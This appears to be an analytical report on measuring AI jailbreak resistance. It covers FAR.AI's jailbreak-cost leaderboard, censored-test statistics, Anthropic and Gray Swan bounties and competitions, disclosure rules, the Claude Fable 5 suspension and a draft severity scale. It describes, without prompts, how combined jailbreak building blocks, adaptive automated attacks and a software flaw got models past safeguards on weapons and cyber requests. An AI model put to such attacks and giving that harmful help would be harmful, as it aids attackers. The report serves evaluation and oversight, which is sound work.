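In June and July 2026, FAR.AI tested leading models from four developers and estimated what an attacker would pay to find a universal jailbreak for each (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, *AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The testers started with 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, most of them adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red teamer chose another 500 by hand.

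All 1,500 combinations then went through up to three rounds of testing on harmful requests in five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Each combination was first tested on eight requests in each subject. If it worked on at least half of them, it was tested on 24 new ones, and if it worked on half of those, it was tested on the full set of 72. Timm and colleagues counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the full set in at least one subject.

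| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The average cost is the money spent on testing a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. It assumes that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit, and it depends on what the developer charges for using the model. Grok 4.5 had 3.5 times as many working jailbreaks as Gemini 3.1 Pro, and each cost only about a fifth as much to find, because testing Gemini also cost more in total. If a developer halved its prices, its average cost per jailbreak would halve even though its safeguards hadn't changed, so a regulator should also ask for the number of queries.

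The estimated cost depends even more on the kind of attacker assumed. Timm and colleagues note that a real attacker may need only one jailbreak, and that some of the successes are minor variants of each other. Their second estimate therefore assumes an attacker who tries combinations one at a time, screens each on eight requests, and runs those that pass on about 100 to make sure they are reliable. The cost is the price of an attempt, multiplied by the average number of attempts per combination and by the number of combinations the attacker tries before one succeeds. A further factor raises the cost if the successes share the same ingredients. A third estimate assumes an attacker who skips the screening and runs every combination on the larger set.

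*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives $24 as the cost of breaking Grok 4.5's cyber safeguards, which is the simple average. The second method gives $206 and the third $954. The announcement also says that Gemini 3.1 Pro broke for under $300, which is true of the simple average, but the second method gives $307 or more in every subject. The order of the models stayed the same under every setting that Timm and colleagues tried, so the ranking is much more robust than the dollar figures.

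A single price per model can also hide changes in opposite directions across subjects. The expert's combinations included 10 universal jailbreaks for biological requests on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in the other four subjects the number was similar or higher on Grok 4.5.

The biological results need caution because the automatic judge missed many real failures. Red teamers at FAR.AI labelled 600 answers by hand and compared their labels with the judge's verdicts. The judge wrongly flagged only 2.3% of harmless answers, but it missed 23.6% of real failures overall and 33% of those in biology. If it missed a third of the failures for every jailbreak, one that worked on every biological request would score only 67%, below the 75% needed to count. The miss rate must have varied somewhat between jailbreaks, since 10 passed on Grok 4.3. Random search found no universal jailbreak for biology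 on Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the judge may have missed some, so this is weaker evidence of good safeguards than it appears.

The judge's miss rate is unknown for the best-defended models. It can only be measured on real failures, and there were none among the 200 answers from earlier Anthropic and OpenAI models in FAR.AI's check.

FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies. These cost more to run, but Timm and colleagues say they can be particularly effective against the strongest safeguards. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) supports this. It used four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful goals. The two models blocked almost all attacks that disguised a request in a fixed way, and most of the successful attacks were adaptive. Fable 5's clean result on the leaderboard therefore does not cover the kind of attack most likely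 to break it.

### Tests that end without a break

The hours testers spend before a safeguard breaks are time-to-event data, like the months before a patient relapses. Such data nearly always include cases in which the event hasn't happened by the end of the study. If testers stop after 40 hours without breaking the safeguard, the result shows only that they would need more than 40 hours to break it. Statisticians call such a result right-censored.

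Leaving out tests that end without a break makes safeguards look weaker than they are. Suppose one test finds a break after two hours, another finds one after five, and a third stops at 40 hours without finding any. The average time to a break in the first two tests is 3.5 hours. If the chance of a break is the same in every hour, a better estimate divides the number of breaks by the total hours worked in all three tests. That gives two breaks in 47 hours, or one per 23.5 hours.

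When no test has produced a break, that estimate is zero, which is plainly too optimistic. An upper limit is more useful. Let λ be the average number of breaks per hour of testing, and assume that it is constant. The chance of getting through T hours without a break is then

e^(−λT)

Setting this equal to 5% gives λ = −ln(0.05)/T, and since −ln(0.05) is 2.996, the upper limit is about

λ = 3/T

Thirty hours of testing without a break give a 95% upper limit of 0.1 breaks per hour, or an average of at least 10 hours per break. If the true rate were higher, a test of this length would have produced at least one break more than 95% of the time. The testing time needed grows in proportion to the average a developer wants to show. Showing an average of at least 100 hours per break takes 300 hours of testing without one, which is expensive because specialists do the testing.

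Participants in a public bounty spent an estimated 1,000 hours testing Claude Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, according to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*. That would put the upper limit on their rate of finding one at 0.003 per hour. The limit applies only to universal jailbreaks and to those testers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* reports that within three days of the model's release, the US government had learned of a method Amazon researchers had used to bypass the model's safeguards.

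FAR.AI's figure of over $14,000 comes from the same reasoning, but counts combinations instead of hours. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, the 95% upper limit on the share that would work is about 3 in 1,000, and Timm and colleagues convert such a limit into dollars. The figure depends heavily on the size of the test, and would have roughly doubled if they had tried twice as many combinations and still found none that worked. It can't show whether Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to break, and the same figure is also given for the biological safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

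Timm and colleagues interpret this limit as the least an attacker will have to spend, with 95% confidence, if a universal jailbreak exists. That seems too strong, because the limit applies to the average cost. If 3 combinations in 1,000 worked, an attacker would need to try 333 on average, but one attacker in four would succeed within the first 96 and pay much less.

A single break also leaves a lot of uncertainty. Under the same assumption of a constant chance, one break after seven hours is compatible with a true average of about two to 280 hours (a 95% interval). With one break on each model, the Institute's 40-fold difference is compatible with a true ratio of roughly 1 to more than 1,500. The second model was probably harder to break, since the testers needed a new technique for it and only a public one for the first, but the 40-fold estimate is very imprecise. Ten independent breaks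 of the same system would narrow the interval for its true average to about 0.6 to 2.1 times the measured average.

### Why the chance is rarely constant

All of these calculations assume that a break is as likely in the tenth hour as in the first. That is doubtful for expert testing, because testers have to learn how a system's layers respond before they can design an attack on them. For example, testers might have no chance of success in the first 30 hours and a 30% chance in each hour after that. A 30-hour test would then produce no breaks, and the calculated upper limit would be 0.1 breaks per hour. Three more hours of testing would produce a break about two times in three.

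The chance can also fall, because testers may try familiar techniques first and run short of ideas later. Tests with the same total hours can therefore provide very different evidence. If nobody succeeds, 100 people working for an hour each and one person working for 100 hours both give a limit of 0.03 breaks per hour. The first test shows that quick attacks fail, but it would miss any jailbreak that takes a day to develop. The second shows that one person ran out of ideas. A report should list how long each tester worked as well as the total hours.

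Adding up the hours of people with different skills causes a similar problem. Suppose that testers spend 300 hours on a model without breaking its safeguards, which gives an upper limit of 0.01 breaks per hour. If novices with no real chance of success worked 270 of those hours, only the other 30 are evidence about specialists, and the limit for specialists is 0.1 per hour. A developer could therefore lower its reported limit tenfold by hiring cheaper, less skilled testers for the extra hours.

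Tests take less time when testers can reuse earlier discoveries. The 10 minutes in the Institute's comparison don't include the time someone else spent discovering the public technique. Testers who have broken last year's model also bring what they learned to this year's. Davies said that in the two years to late 2025, the Institute's attackers had developed more sophisticated methods every time the defenders made progress. So if a developer's models take seven hours to break two years in a row, the safeguards may have improved a good deal, because the testers have improved too. Davies calls hours "a pretty rough metric" and says the team is working on better ones.

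AI now does part of the search for jailbreaks. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* mentions universal jailbreaks that the company found through "intensive automated red-teaming". SC Media reports that Anthropic's automated attackers had up to 400 turns per attempt and could go back a step when a safeguard blocked them. On tasks that Anthropic describes as mostly simple, they succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8.

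An expert who starts an automated search in the morning and finds a jailbreak in the evening may have worked for only 20 minutes. If testers count only their own hours, better tools will make the safeguards seem weaker even when the safeguards haven't changed. Human hours, running time, the number of queries and the computing bill all need separate entries.

Testers' access to the system also affects how long they need to break a safeguard. For tests of its safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI gave the Institute's team unreleased prototypes, versions of the model with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of the model that monitors conversations. It also switched off some safeguards and account enforcement so that the team could examine one part of the system at a time. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses quickly, but an outsider with the same skills would probably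 need longer.

### Recording the attacker's skill

The Institute expects a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a jailbreak like the one its experts found. It doesn't say how much longer, and an expert's hours probably don't convert to a novice's at a fixed rate.

FAR.AI's results come closest to measuring how much expertise helps an attacker. Random search is a rough stand-in for an attacker who has good tools but no judgement. On Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of those the expert chose, or 12 times the share. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 1.8% and 46%, a factor of about 26. If the advantage of expertise can double from one model to another, a regulator can't estimate how a novice would fare by multiplying an expert's result by a standard number.

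However, safeguards that were weaker against random attacks also tended to be weaker against expert ones. Across the ten pairs of model and subject for Grok and Gemini, Timm and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.93 between the success rates of random and expert attacks. A regulator may therefore be able to use cheap random testing to identify which subjects need an expert's attention.

Testers could record skill on a three-level scale. A novice has never attacked an AI system and relies on instructions written by others, a skilled tester adapts known techniques, and a specialist can develop new ones. Adding years of experience to each level could make the scale more concrete. The Institute already grades its cyber tasks this way, from apprentice tasks that need less than a year of experience to expert tasks that typically need more than ten.

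The technique should have its own entry. According to SecurityBrief UK, Anthropic has published a draft scale for grading jailbreaks, and two of its four measures concern effort. One is the skill needed to turn a jailbreak into a practical attack. The other is how hard the technique is to discover. Anyone may be able to look it up, ordinary red teaming may find it, or only specialists may be able to work it out. This is probably easier to check than a tester's skill, because an inspector can search for a published technique but has to take a tester's experience largely on trust.

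With these entries, the Institute's two results would read "specialist, public technique, 10 minutes" and "specialist, new technique, over seven hours". The first is more worrying for a regulator concerned about novices, because the expert's skill may have mattered little and a novice who found the same technique online might need hardly more time. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, some of the building blocks in FAR.AI's successful jailbreaks take about 15 minutes to find with an ordinary web search.

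The entry for the technique also needs a date, because a new jailbreak remains difficult only while few people know it. If its discoverer posts it online before the developer blocks it, a task that took a specialist seven hours may take others a few minutes.

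## Bug bounties and public competitions

Specialist testers are scarce and expensive, so some developers also offer prizes to outsiders. A bug bounty pays people for reporting flaws in a product. Software companies have used bounties for decades, and a few AI developers now run them for jailbreaks. A public competition is similar, but usually covers many firms' models at once and ranks the people who break them. Both produce large counts of attempts, hours and testers, any of which could be the denominator of a failure rate.

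The number of flaws on record depends on decisions by the organiser and the testers. The organiser chooses who may enter, what they must achieve and which reports are valid. Testers decide whether the prize is worth their time, and anyone who finds a jailbreak can report it, sell it, post it online or keep it. Someone whose jailbreak works on only half the target questions may not submit it if it would earn little, in which case the developer never learns of it.

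### Anthropic's first bounty and its public demo

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's first large bounty for universal jailbreaks, which tested a prototype set of classifiers guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. Anthropic invited 405 of the 800 applicants, based on their available time, experience and ethical judgement. Testers received ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak, depending on how many questions it got answered. An AI judge compared each answer with those of a model without safeguards, and an answer passed if it scored at least half as much. For most of the programme, testers could try once more after learning which answers had passed.

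Only 183 of the 405 were active, meaning they had sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers had blocked them at least three times. They submitted 113 reports, none of which contained passing answers to all ten questions. Nine contained passing answers to more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report had more than five passing answers.

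Anthropic's headline figure of over 3,000 hours is cautious, since the estimate from usage logs was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. That estimate may still be too high, because the researchers calibrated it against testers' self-reported hours. The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it far too strict to sell.

The choice of questions and the scoring both affected the result. More than 30 reports included a passing answer to the easiest question, but only four included one to the hardest. The highest-scoring reports mostly exploited the scoring, for example with long answers that collected points for technical detail of little use to an attacker. One report seemed at first to succeed on every question, but a software error had let some text through after the output classifier flagged it. Sharma and colleagues blamed the error, not the classifiers,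 and did not count the report as a universal jailbreak. That makes sense in a study of classifiers, but a failure rate for a whole public product should include such errors, because an attacker could exploit them just as well as a weak classifier.

Anthropic then opened a demo to the public for a week in February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), nobody got the model to answer all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak and another a borderline universal one.

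When Anthropic reported this result, it counted only the 339 testers who had passed at least one question. They spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. In all, 13,960 people tried the demo, spending over 10,000 hours on more than 800,000 chats. The four who finished are 1.2% of the 339 testers and 0.03% of everyone who tried the demo.

Anthropic used the smaller group to focus on people with jailbreaking experience, but the filter selects people by their success. If the safeguards improved and more testers failed on the first question, those testers would drop out of the denominator, and the success rate among the rest could stay the same or rise.

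The automatic judge also made mistakes. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those for one question. Anthropic estimated that regrading would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of submissions. When only four people finish, even one wrong verdict can noticeably change the result. Anthropic therefore regraded the submissions of two people who had passed the seventh question but not the eighth.

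### One serious find in 198,000 attempts

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar bounty for the successor to these classifiers. The new classifiers guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5, and testers again had eight target questions about weapons. The paper defines a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that gets passing answers to more than five of them. Testers found one such vulnerability across about 198,000 attempts and an estimated 1,736 hours. No attack got passing answers to all eight questions.

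In Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, testers made 0.005 serious finds per thousand attempts, or 0.58 per thousand hours. The paper does not give the number of testers, so the rate per tester can't be calculated. It publicises the rate per attempt, the least informative of the three. Testers averaged about 114 attempts an hour, or nearly two a minute, so scripts probably sent many of them. A tester who sends 10,000 slight variations of a failed prompt lowers the rate per attempt without showing much about the safeguards, and the rate per hour is harder to lower this way.

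Cunningham and colleagues use the rate per attempt to compare four versions of the system. The oldest checks requests and answers separately. The second checks each answer together with the request, and the third screens everything with a classifier that needs little compute before using one that needs more. The version in production also uses signals from inside the model.

| System | Serious finds | Attempts | Finds per thousand attempts |
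|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 |
| Combined request and answer | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 |
| Two-stage | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 |
| Production | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 |

The newest system's rate is just over a quarter of the oldest's, but it is based on a single find. If the two systems were equally hard to break, so that their 14 finds fell at random among their 893,000 attempts, the newest system would have had one find or none about 15% of the time. It may well be stronger, but these counts are too small to show that.

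The bounty's terms also changed for the last two systems. Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and showed testers example questions with their scoring guides. These changes probably helped or motivated testers. But Anthropic also cut the rewards for attacks that answered fewer questions, so someone with an attack that answered only six had less reason to submit it, even though it would have counted as a serious find.

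A bounty in which nobody finds a universal jailbreak is only weak evidence that none exists. For the two-stage system, no bounty participant got answers to all the questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would give. But Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for that system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The 3/T limit from the previous section would put the production system's rate of universal jailbreaks below 0.0017 per hour, but only for people like those who entered the bounty.

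### Two failure rates from one competition

Gray Swan publishes much larger numbers from its public competitions. In one set of figures, 4,508 testers sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and achieved 157,308 breaks. These figures appear beneath its newest competition, Hazard Hunt November '26 (November 16 to 27, 2026). They most likely describe that competition, although its entry lists 24 models. They can't be totals for all 19 of Gray Swan's competitions, which covered 147 models and 8.5 million conversations, because that many conversations would contain at least 8.5 million messages.

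Dividing the number of breaks by the number of messages gives a failure rate of 2.8%. But 26% of the testers (1,179) achieved at least one break. A firm that wanted to look safe would report the 2.8%, although both percentages are correct.

Testers sent about 1,260 messages each on average. If every message had had the same 2.8% chance of success, almost everyone who sent that many would have achieved a break. Yet 74% of testers achieved none, so their skill must have varied enormously, or many of them sent a few messages and gave up. Those who succeeded averaged 133 breaks each. The rate per message therefore depends heavily on how much a successful minority took part, and it would be a poor guide to how a typical user would fare.

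Gray Swan counts each message as an attempt, although a jailbreak can take a whole conversation. If conversations averaged five messages (a hypothetical figure), the same number of breaks would give a success rate of nearly 14% per conversation.

The differences between models are more useful to a regulator, because the same crowd attacked the models under the same rules. In the November competition, the Gray Swan figures range from 0.3% of attempts for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Even this comparison could mislead if the best testers concentrated on certain models.

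An earlier competition, run by Gray Swan (2025) and UK AISI in spring 2025, produced an even wider gap between two rates. Participants tried to make AI agents break their rules and succeeded in 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts, or 3.4%. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a benchmark built from the competition's data, on which attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time against every agent tested. The 3.4% rate includes the failed attempts participants made while looking for attacks that worked. An attacker who obtained a collection of those working attacks could skip most of the failures. Neither figure measures help with weapons, since the competition covered many kinds of rule-breaking by agents.

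A success rate per tester depends on who counts as a tester. In a contest described in HackerOne's *Inside the AI Red Teaming CTF*, 504 people registered and 217 played, so the success rate per registrant would be less than half the rate per player.

### How the terms change the count

Anthropic's public demo shows how a test's duration can affect its result. If the demo had closed after five days, Anthropic could have reported that nobody had got through all eight questions in thousands of hours of testing. Over the next two days, four participants did. Anthropic deliberately left the classifiers unchanged throughout.

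The effect of prize money is harder to isolate. All four successes came after Anthropic announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 on the third day of the demo, but by then the testers had also had more time to learn. The first bounty paid out $95,000, including almost $3,000 for answering surveys. The rest comes to about $20 an hour over 4,720 hours, probably far less than a specialist could earn elsewhere. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that testers might have found more powerful attacks with a stronger incentive.

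Jailbreak bounties also compete with other bounties for skilled people. OpenAI now offers nearly $172,000 for exceptional critical security flaws (Ticong, 2026, *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*), about five times Anthropic's top reward for a jailbreak in the tests above. People who can do both kinds of work therefore have a good reason to look for security flaws instead. If fewer experts then looked for jailbreaks, the number found could fall even if the safeguards had not improved.

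The results of a competition depend on what the prizes reward as well as on their size. In the 2025 competition, Gray Swan offered $100 to each of the first 50 newcomers to achieve a break, and fast-tracked job interviews to the ten people with the most breaks. The $100 prizes encourage more people to achieve one break, which raises the share of testers who succeed. The interviews encourage people who have already succeeded to keep going, which raises the number of breaks per tester. An organiser could raise either rate by moving money from one kind of prize to the other.

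Entry rules and publicity affect who takes part. An open, well-publicised event attracts curious people who try a few prompts and leave, so the success rate per tester falls. It may also attract unusual talent that a selection panel would miss. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the best performer on Gray Swan's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne.

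The supply of testers changes over time too. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to attack leading models, because attacking AI agents takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. Gray Swan's community has stayed at about 15,000 people, but keeping them interested has taken a lot of work. A developer that ran the same bounty every year could therefore see its count fall because good testers had left. To interpret the trend, a regulator would need to know the prizes, the rules, the testers' skills and the hours they worked.

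### Estimating the flaws that nobody has found

When two testers independently find the same jailbreak, the overlap gives some indication of how many others remain. Ecologists similarly estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and checking what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose two teams attack the same unchanged system. The first finds n₁ flaws, the second finds n₂, and m flaws are on both lists. If every flaw is equally easy to find and the teams work independently, the estimated total is

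N = n₁ × n₂ / m

If one team found 20 flaws and another found 15, with six on both lists, the estimated total would be 50. Together the teams would have found 29 different flaws, leaving about 21 undiscovered. If only three flaws were on both lists, the estimated total would double to 100.

The assumption that all flaws are equally easy to find is badly wrong for jailbreaks. If a system had 10 easy flaws that every team finds and 1,000 hard ones, each with a 1% chance of being found by a given team, each team would find about 20 flaws, and two teams would have about 10 in common. The formula would then estimate a total of about 40 flaws, when there are actually 1,010. Testers who read the same forums and try the same techniques also find more of the same flaws than independent testers would, which again makes the estimate too low.

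It is also hard to say what counts as one flaw. Gray Swan reported that one leading participant in the 2025 competition had 924 unique breaks. The competition had 44 target behaviours and 22 models, or 968 combinations, so "unique" probably meant a new combination of behaviour and model, not a new technique. Gray Swan also found that an attack designed for one model often worked on others, so a single technique could have produced dozens of unique breaks. If variants count as separate flaws, the total may be almost unlimited, as FAR.AI's combinations of building blocks suggest.

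A more modest calculation estimates the chance that the next report describes a new flaw, rather than the total number of flaws. That chance is roughly the share of reports so far that describe a flaw reported only once. If 18 of a developer's 40 reports describe such flaws, the chance is about 45%. If the share stays high even though the developer fixes every reported flaw, the developer has little reason to think that few flaws remain. The estimate assumes that the next tester resembles the earlier ones, and it works only if the developer records duplicates. A bounty that pays only the first person to report a flaw discourages the duplicate reports that the calculation needs. Anthropic's latest bounty produced one serious find, which is too few for either method.

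### Confidentiality, grading and firms with no channel

Outsiders can rarely check the count that a developer publishes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. For weapons-related jailbreaks, a researcher has to win a place in a bounty, sign a non-disclosure agreement and accept the developer's grading under a scoring guide the researcher hasn't seen. Anthropic's terms forbid participants from disclosing jailbreaks without its consent, even those it has already fixed. OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

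Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks to developers, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and governments. They argue that developers have an incentive to understate how serious a jailbreak is, because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't show how often this happens, and the agreements they criticise make it difficult to find out, because a researcher whose valid report is rejected may be unable to tell a regulator. In the 2025 competition, by contrast, Gray Swan (2025) had British and US government institutes help judge the submissions.

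Some people may avoid a bounty because of its terms. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote an online commenter with relevant interests who said that signing such an agreement was a lot to ask. One comment isn't enough to estimate how many testers a bounty loses this way, but those who refuse to sign may include people skilled enough to break the model.

Developers have serious reasons for secrecy. Others may copy a jailbreak before it is fixed, and the answers it produces may themselves be dangerous. Details of the defences can also help an attacker, which is why Sharma and colleagues left some out of their paper. Kahn reports that Gray Swan runs private competitions for developers, sometimes using models without guardrails, and admits only vetted people who have signed non-disclosure agreements.

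Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that early publication is dangerous but object to secrecy that continues after a fix. They would keep prompts and harmful answers confidential but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They would also let researchers inform governments and other affected developers, and eventually send reports through an independent clearinghouse. Some jailbreaks work on several firms' models, so publishing a method after one firm has fixed it could expose the others, and a ban on warning those firms is hard to defend for the same reason.

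According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, three other developers, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), exclude jailbreaks from whatever programmes they have for reporting security flaws. Google says that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines, so it prefers to receive reports through the feedback tools in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. They also tried Google's tools and found no way to describe a jailbreak method. SpaceXAI directs reports to an email address. Barton-Cooper sent a universal jailbreak there in October 2025 and received only an automated reply.

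If a regulator compared raw counts of failures found through bounties, a firm with no bounty would have none to report and would look safer than Anthropic or OpenAI, which pay people to find their failures. Counts can mislead even within one firm. Anthropic's programme for weapons-related jailbreaks pays rewards, but participants must be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Its newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 pays nothing and is open to anyone, with no such agreement. If the cyber programme received more reports, the cyber safeguards might be weaker, or submitting a report might be easier.

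## Single reported jailbreaks and how their severity is graded

A count of reported jailbreaks gives the same weight to one that unlocks a few harmless answers and one that gives expert help with a cyber attack to a novice. Governments can't always wait for a count, because a single report may force them to decide within days whether a model can stay in use. In June 2026, US officials made such a decision about Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 without an agreed way to judge how serious the jailbreak was.

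### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a jailbreak of Fable 5. Fable 5 is a restricted version of Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusually strong hacking skills. Within days of its public release, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken it and apparently extracted information useful for cyber attacks. Anthropic did not immediately patch the jailbreak and take the model offline, so the Commerce Department issued an export-control order. According to CNAS, no government had used such powers to restrict an AI model before.

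On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a US government order barring all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic shut off both models for all customers to ensure that it complied, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised other developers to consider whether they need a way to check their users' nationality.

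Anthropic wrote that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The company had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique was used to find a few minor, known software vulnerabilities. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic also pointed to thousands of hours of pre-release testing by its own staff, the US government, UK AISI and private organisations, none of whom had found a universal jailbreak.

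CNAS quotes the administration as attributing the report to a "highly credible trusted partner". The source's credibility is a reason to believe the jailbreak worked, which Anthropic did not really dispute, but it doesn't show how much harm the jailbreak could do.

Fable 5 was still unavailable when CNAS published its analysis on June 26. Anthropic announced the model's return on June 30, according to *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber. The suspension had lasted about two and a half weeks.

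### What officials had to judge

The existence of a jailbreak could not settle whether a model should be suspended because, according to Anthropic, every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks. A rule that suspended any model with a known jailbreak could therefore suspend all of them, and the company argued that it would essentially halt new releases across the industry. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a statutory process with clear rules.

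Officials therefore had to judge how bad this jailbreak was, and an attack success rate would not have helped them much. Even if the technique had worked every time on the demonstrated task, Anthropic could still have replied that the task was harmless, and the government could still have worried about untested tasks. A demonstration shows only the minimum that a jailbreak can unlock. A technique that finds known flaws may or may not find new ones, and somebody has to test that before the two sides can settle their disagreement.

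They also needed a definition of "universal". CNAS notes that, by Anthropic's account, UK AISI developed a jailbreak of Fable 5 for single-message conversations within hours, and within days extended it to longer tasks in which the model works as an agent. Anthropic nevertheless said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Both statements can be true if UK AISI's jailbreak worked on too few kinds of task to count as universal, but an official who read only the first would think the model's safeguards were much weaker than an official who read only the second.

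The decision looks less consistent when compared with the treatment of GPT-5.5. In April 2026, according to CNAS, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours, and the model was still on the market in June. If breadth had been the test, GPT-5.5 would have been the more obvious model to suspend. Officials may have had good reasons to treat the two differently, since OpenAI may have fixed the jailbreak and Fable 5 could probably do more damage once someone bypassed its safeguards. But without a common scale, nobody outside the government could check whether such reasons explained the decision.

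Officials also had milder options than the one they chose. CNAS lists several possible responses to a jailbreak, including patching it, correcting the safeguards more broadly, and limiting access to users with a verified identity. Cutting off public access is the most drastic response on the list.

### Anthropic's draft severity scale

Soon after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, meant to let developers and governments discuss a jailbreak in the same terms. Its five levels are informational (0), low (1), medium (2), high (3) and critical (4), and each is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below. A grader assigns a level by scoring the jailbreak on four axes.

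| Axis | What the grader assesses | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Nothing that other tools don't offer | Expert-level results, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | A single vulnerability | Many different tasks |
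| Ease of weaponization | How much work it takes to turn a known technique into an attack | The attacker needs skill and effort | The model does most of the work |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public, or almost as easy to find |

Capability gain involves expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponization involves skill with language models. A jailbreak scores highly on capability gain if its results would help an experienced hacker and not only a beginner, and it loses points if the model produces many wrong results that only an expert could sort from the right ones. A jailbreak could help greatly with hacking but still score low on ease of weaponization, because few hackers have the skill with language models needed to use it.

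A successful bypass can also score very low on severity. Fable 5's classifiers sort cyber requests into four categories. Requests in the worst category, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power station, help attackers far more than defenders. The second category includes work that security professionals do every day, such as breaking into a client's network to test it, and Anthropic blocks this work until it can limit access to people it trusts. The third is more useful for defence than attack, and the classifiers block much of it only as a safety margin. The fourth, which includes ordinary debugging, is benign. A simple tally would count a jailbreak that unlocks only the third category as a failure, but Anthropic does not consider that category highly concerning.

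The grader adds the four scores, and the sum determines the initial level. Addition is reasonable if the scores are roughly logarithmic, with each extra point standing for a several-fold increase, because adding points then amounts to multiplying the underlying quantities. If each point meant a tripling (an invented figure), two more points for capability gain and one for breadth would make a jailbreak 27 times as serious. But a logarithmic scale can't represent zero, and a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools does no extra damage however widely it spreads. Anthropic handles this case with a separate rule that if the capability gain is zero, grading stops and the jailbreak is at level 0.

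The sum can hide large differences. Suppose all four axes ran from 0 to 4. A jailbreak that gave experts a powerful new weapon but was hard to obtain and use might score 4, 2, 1 and 1. Another that gave beginners slight help and was widely available online might score 1, 1, 3 and 3. Both add up to 8, but the first technique should be kept secret while the developer works on a fix, whereas it is too late to keep the second secret. A regulator would need the four scores as well as the level.

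Graders can raise the initial level if they think the scores understate the risk, but they cannot lower it. Anthropic gives three example reasons for raising it. The jailbreak may already have produced something dangerous, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. The developer may have no way to fix it soon. Or the jailbreak may be much worse when combined with other unfixed ones.

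The floor makes sense because developers will often grade jailbreaks of their own models. Once the scores are in, a developer can't argue that special circumstances reduce a critical jailbreak to medium. But the floor doesn't constrain the scores themselves, so a developer that wanted a low level could give a low score for capability gain, and a zero there ends the grading.

The June dispute was largely about this axis. If Anthropic described the demonstration accurately, the capability gain was zero and the jailbreak was at level 0. An official who suspected that the technique could find flaws beyond the reach of other models would have scored it higher. Applying the scale would not have settled who was right, but it would have made clear what to test.

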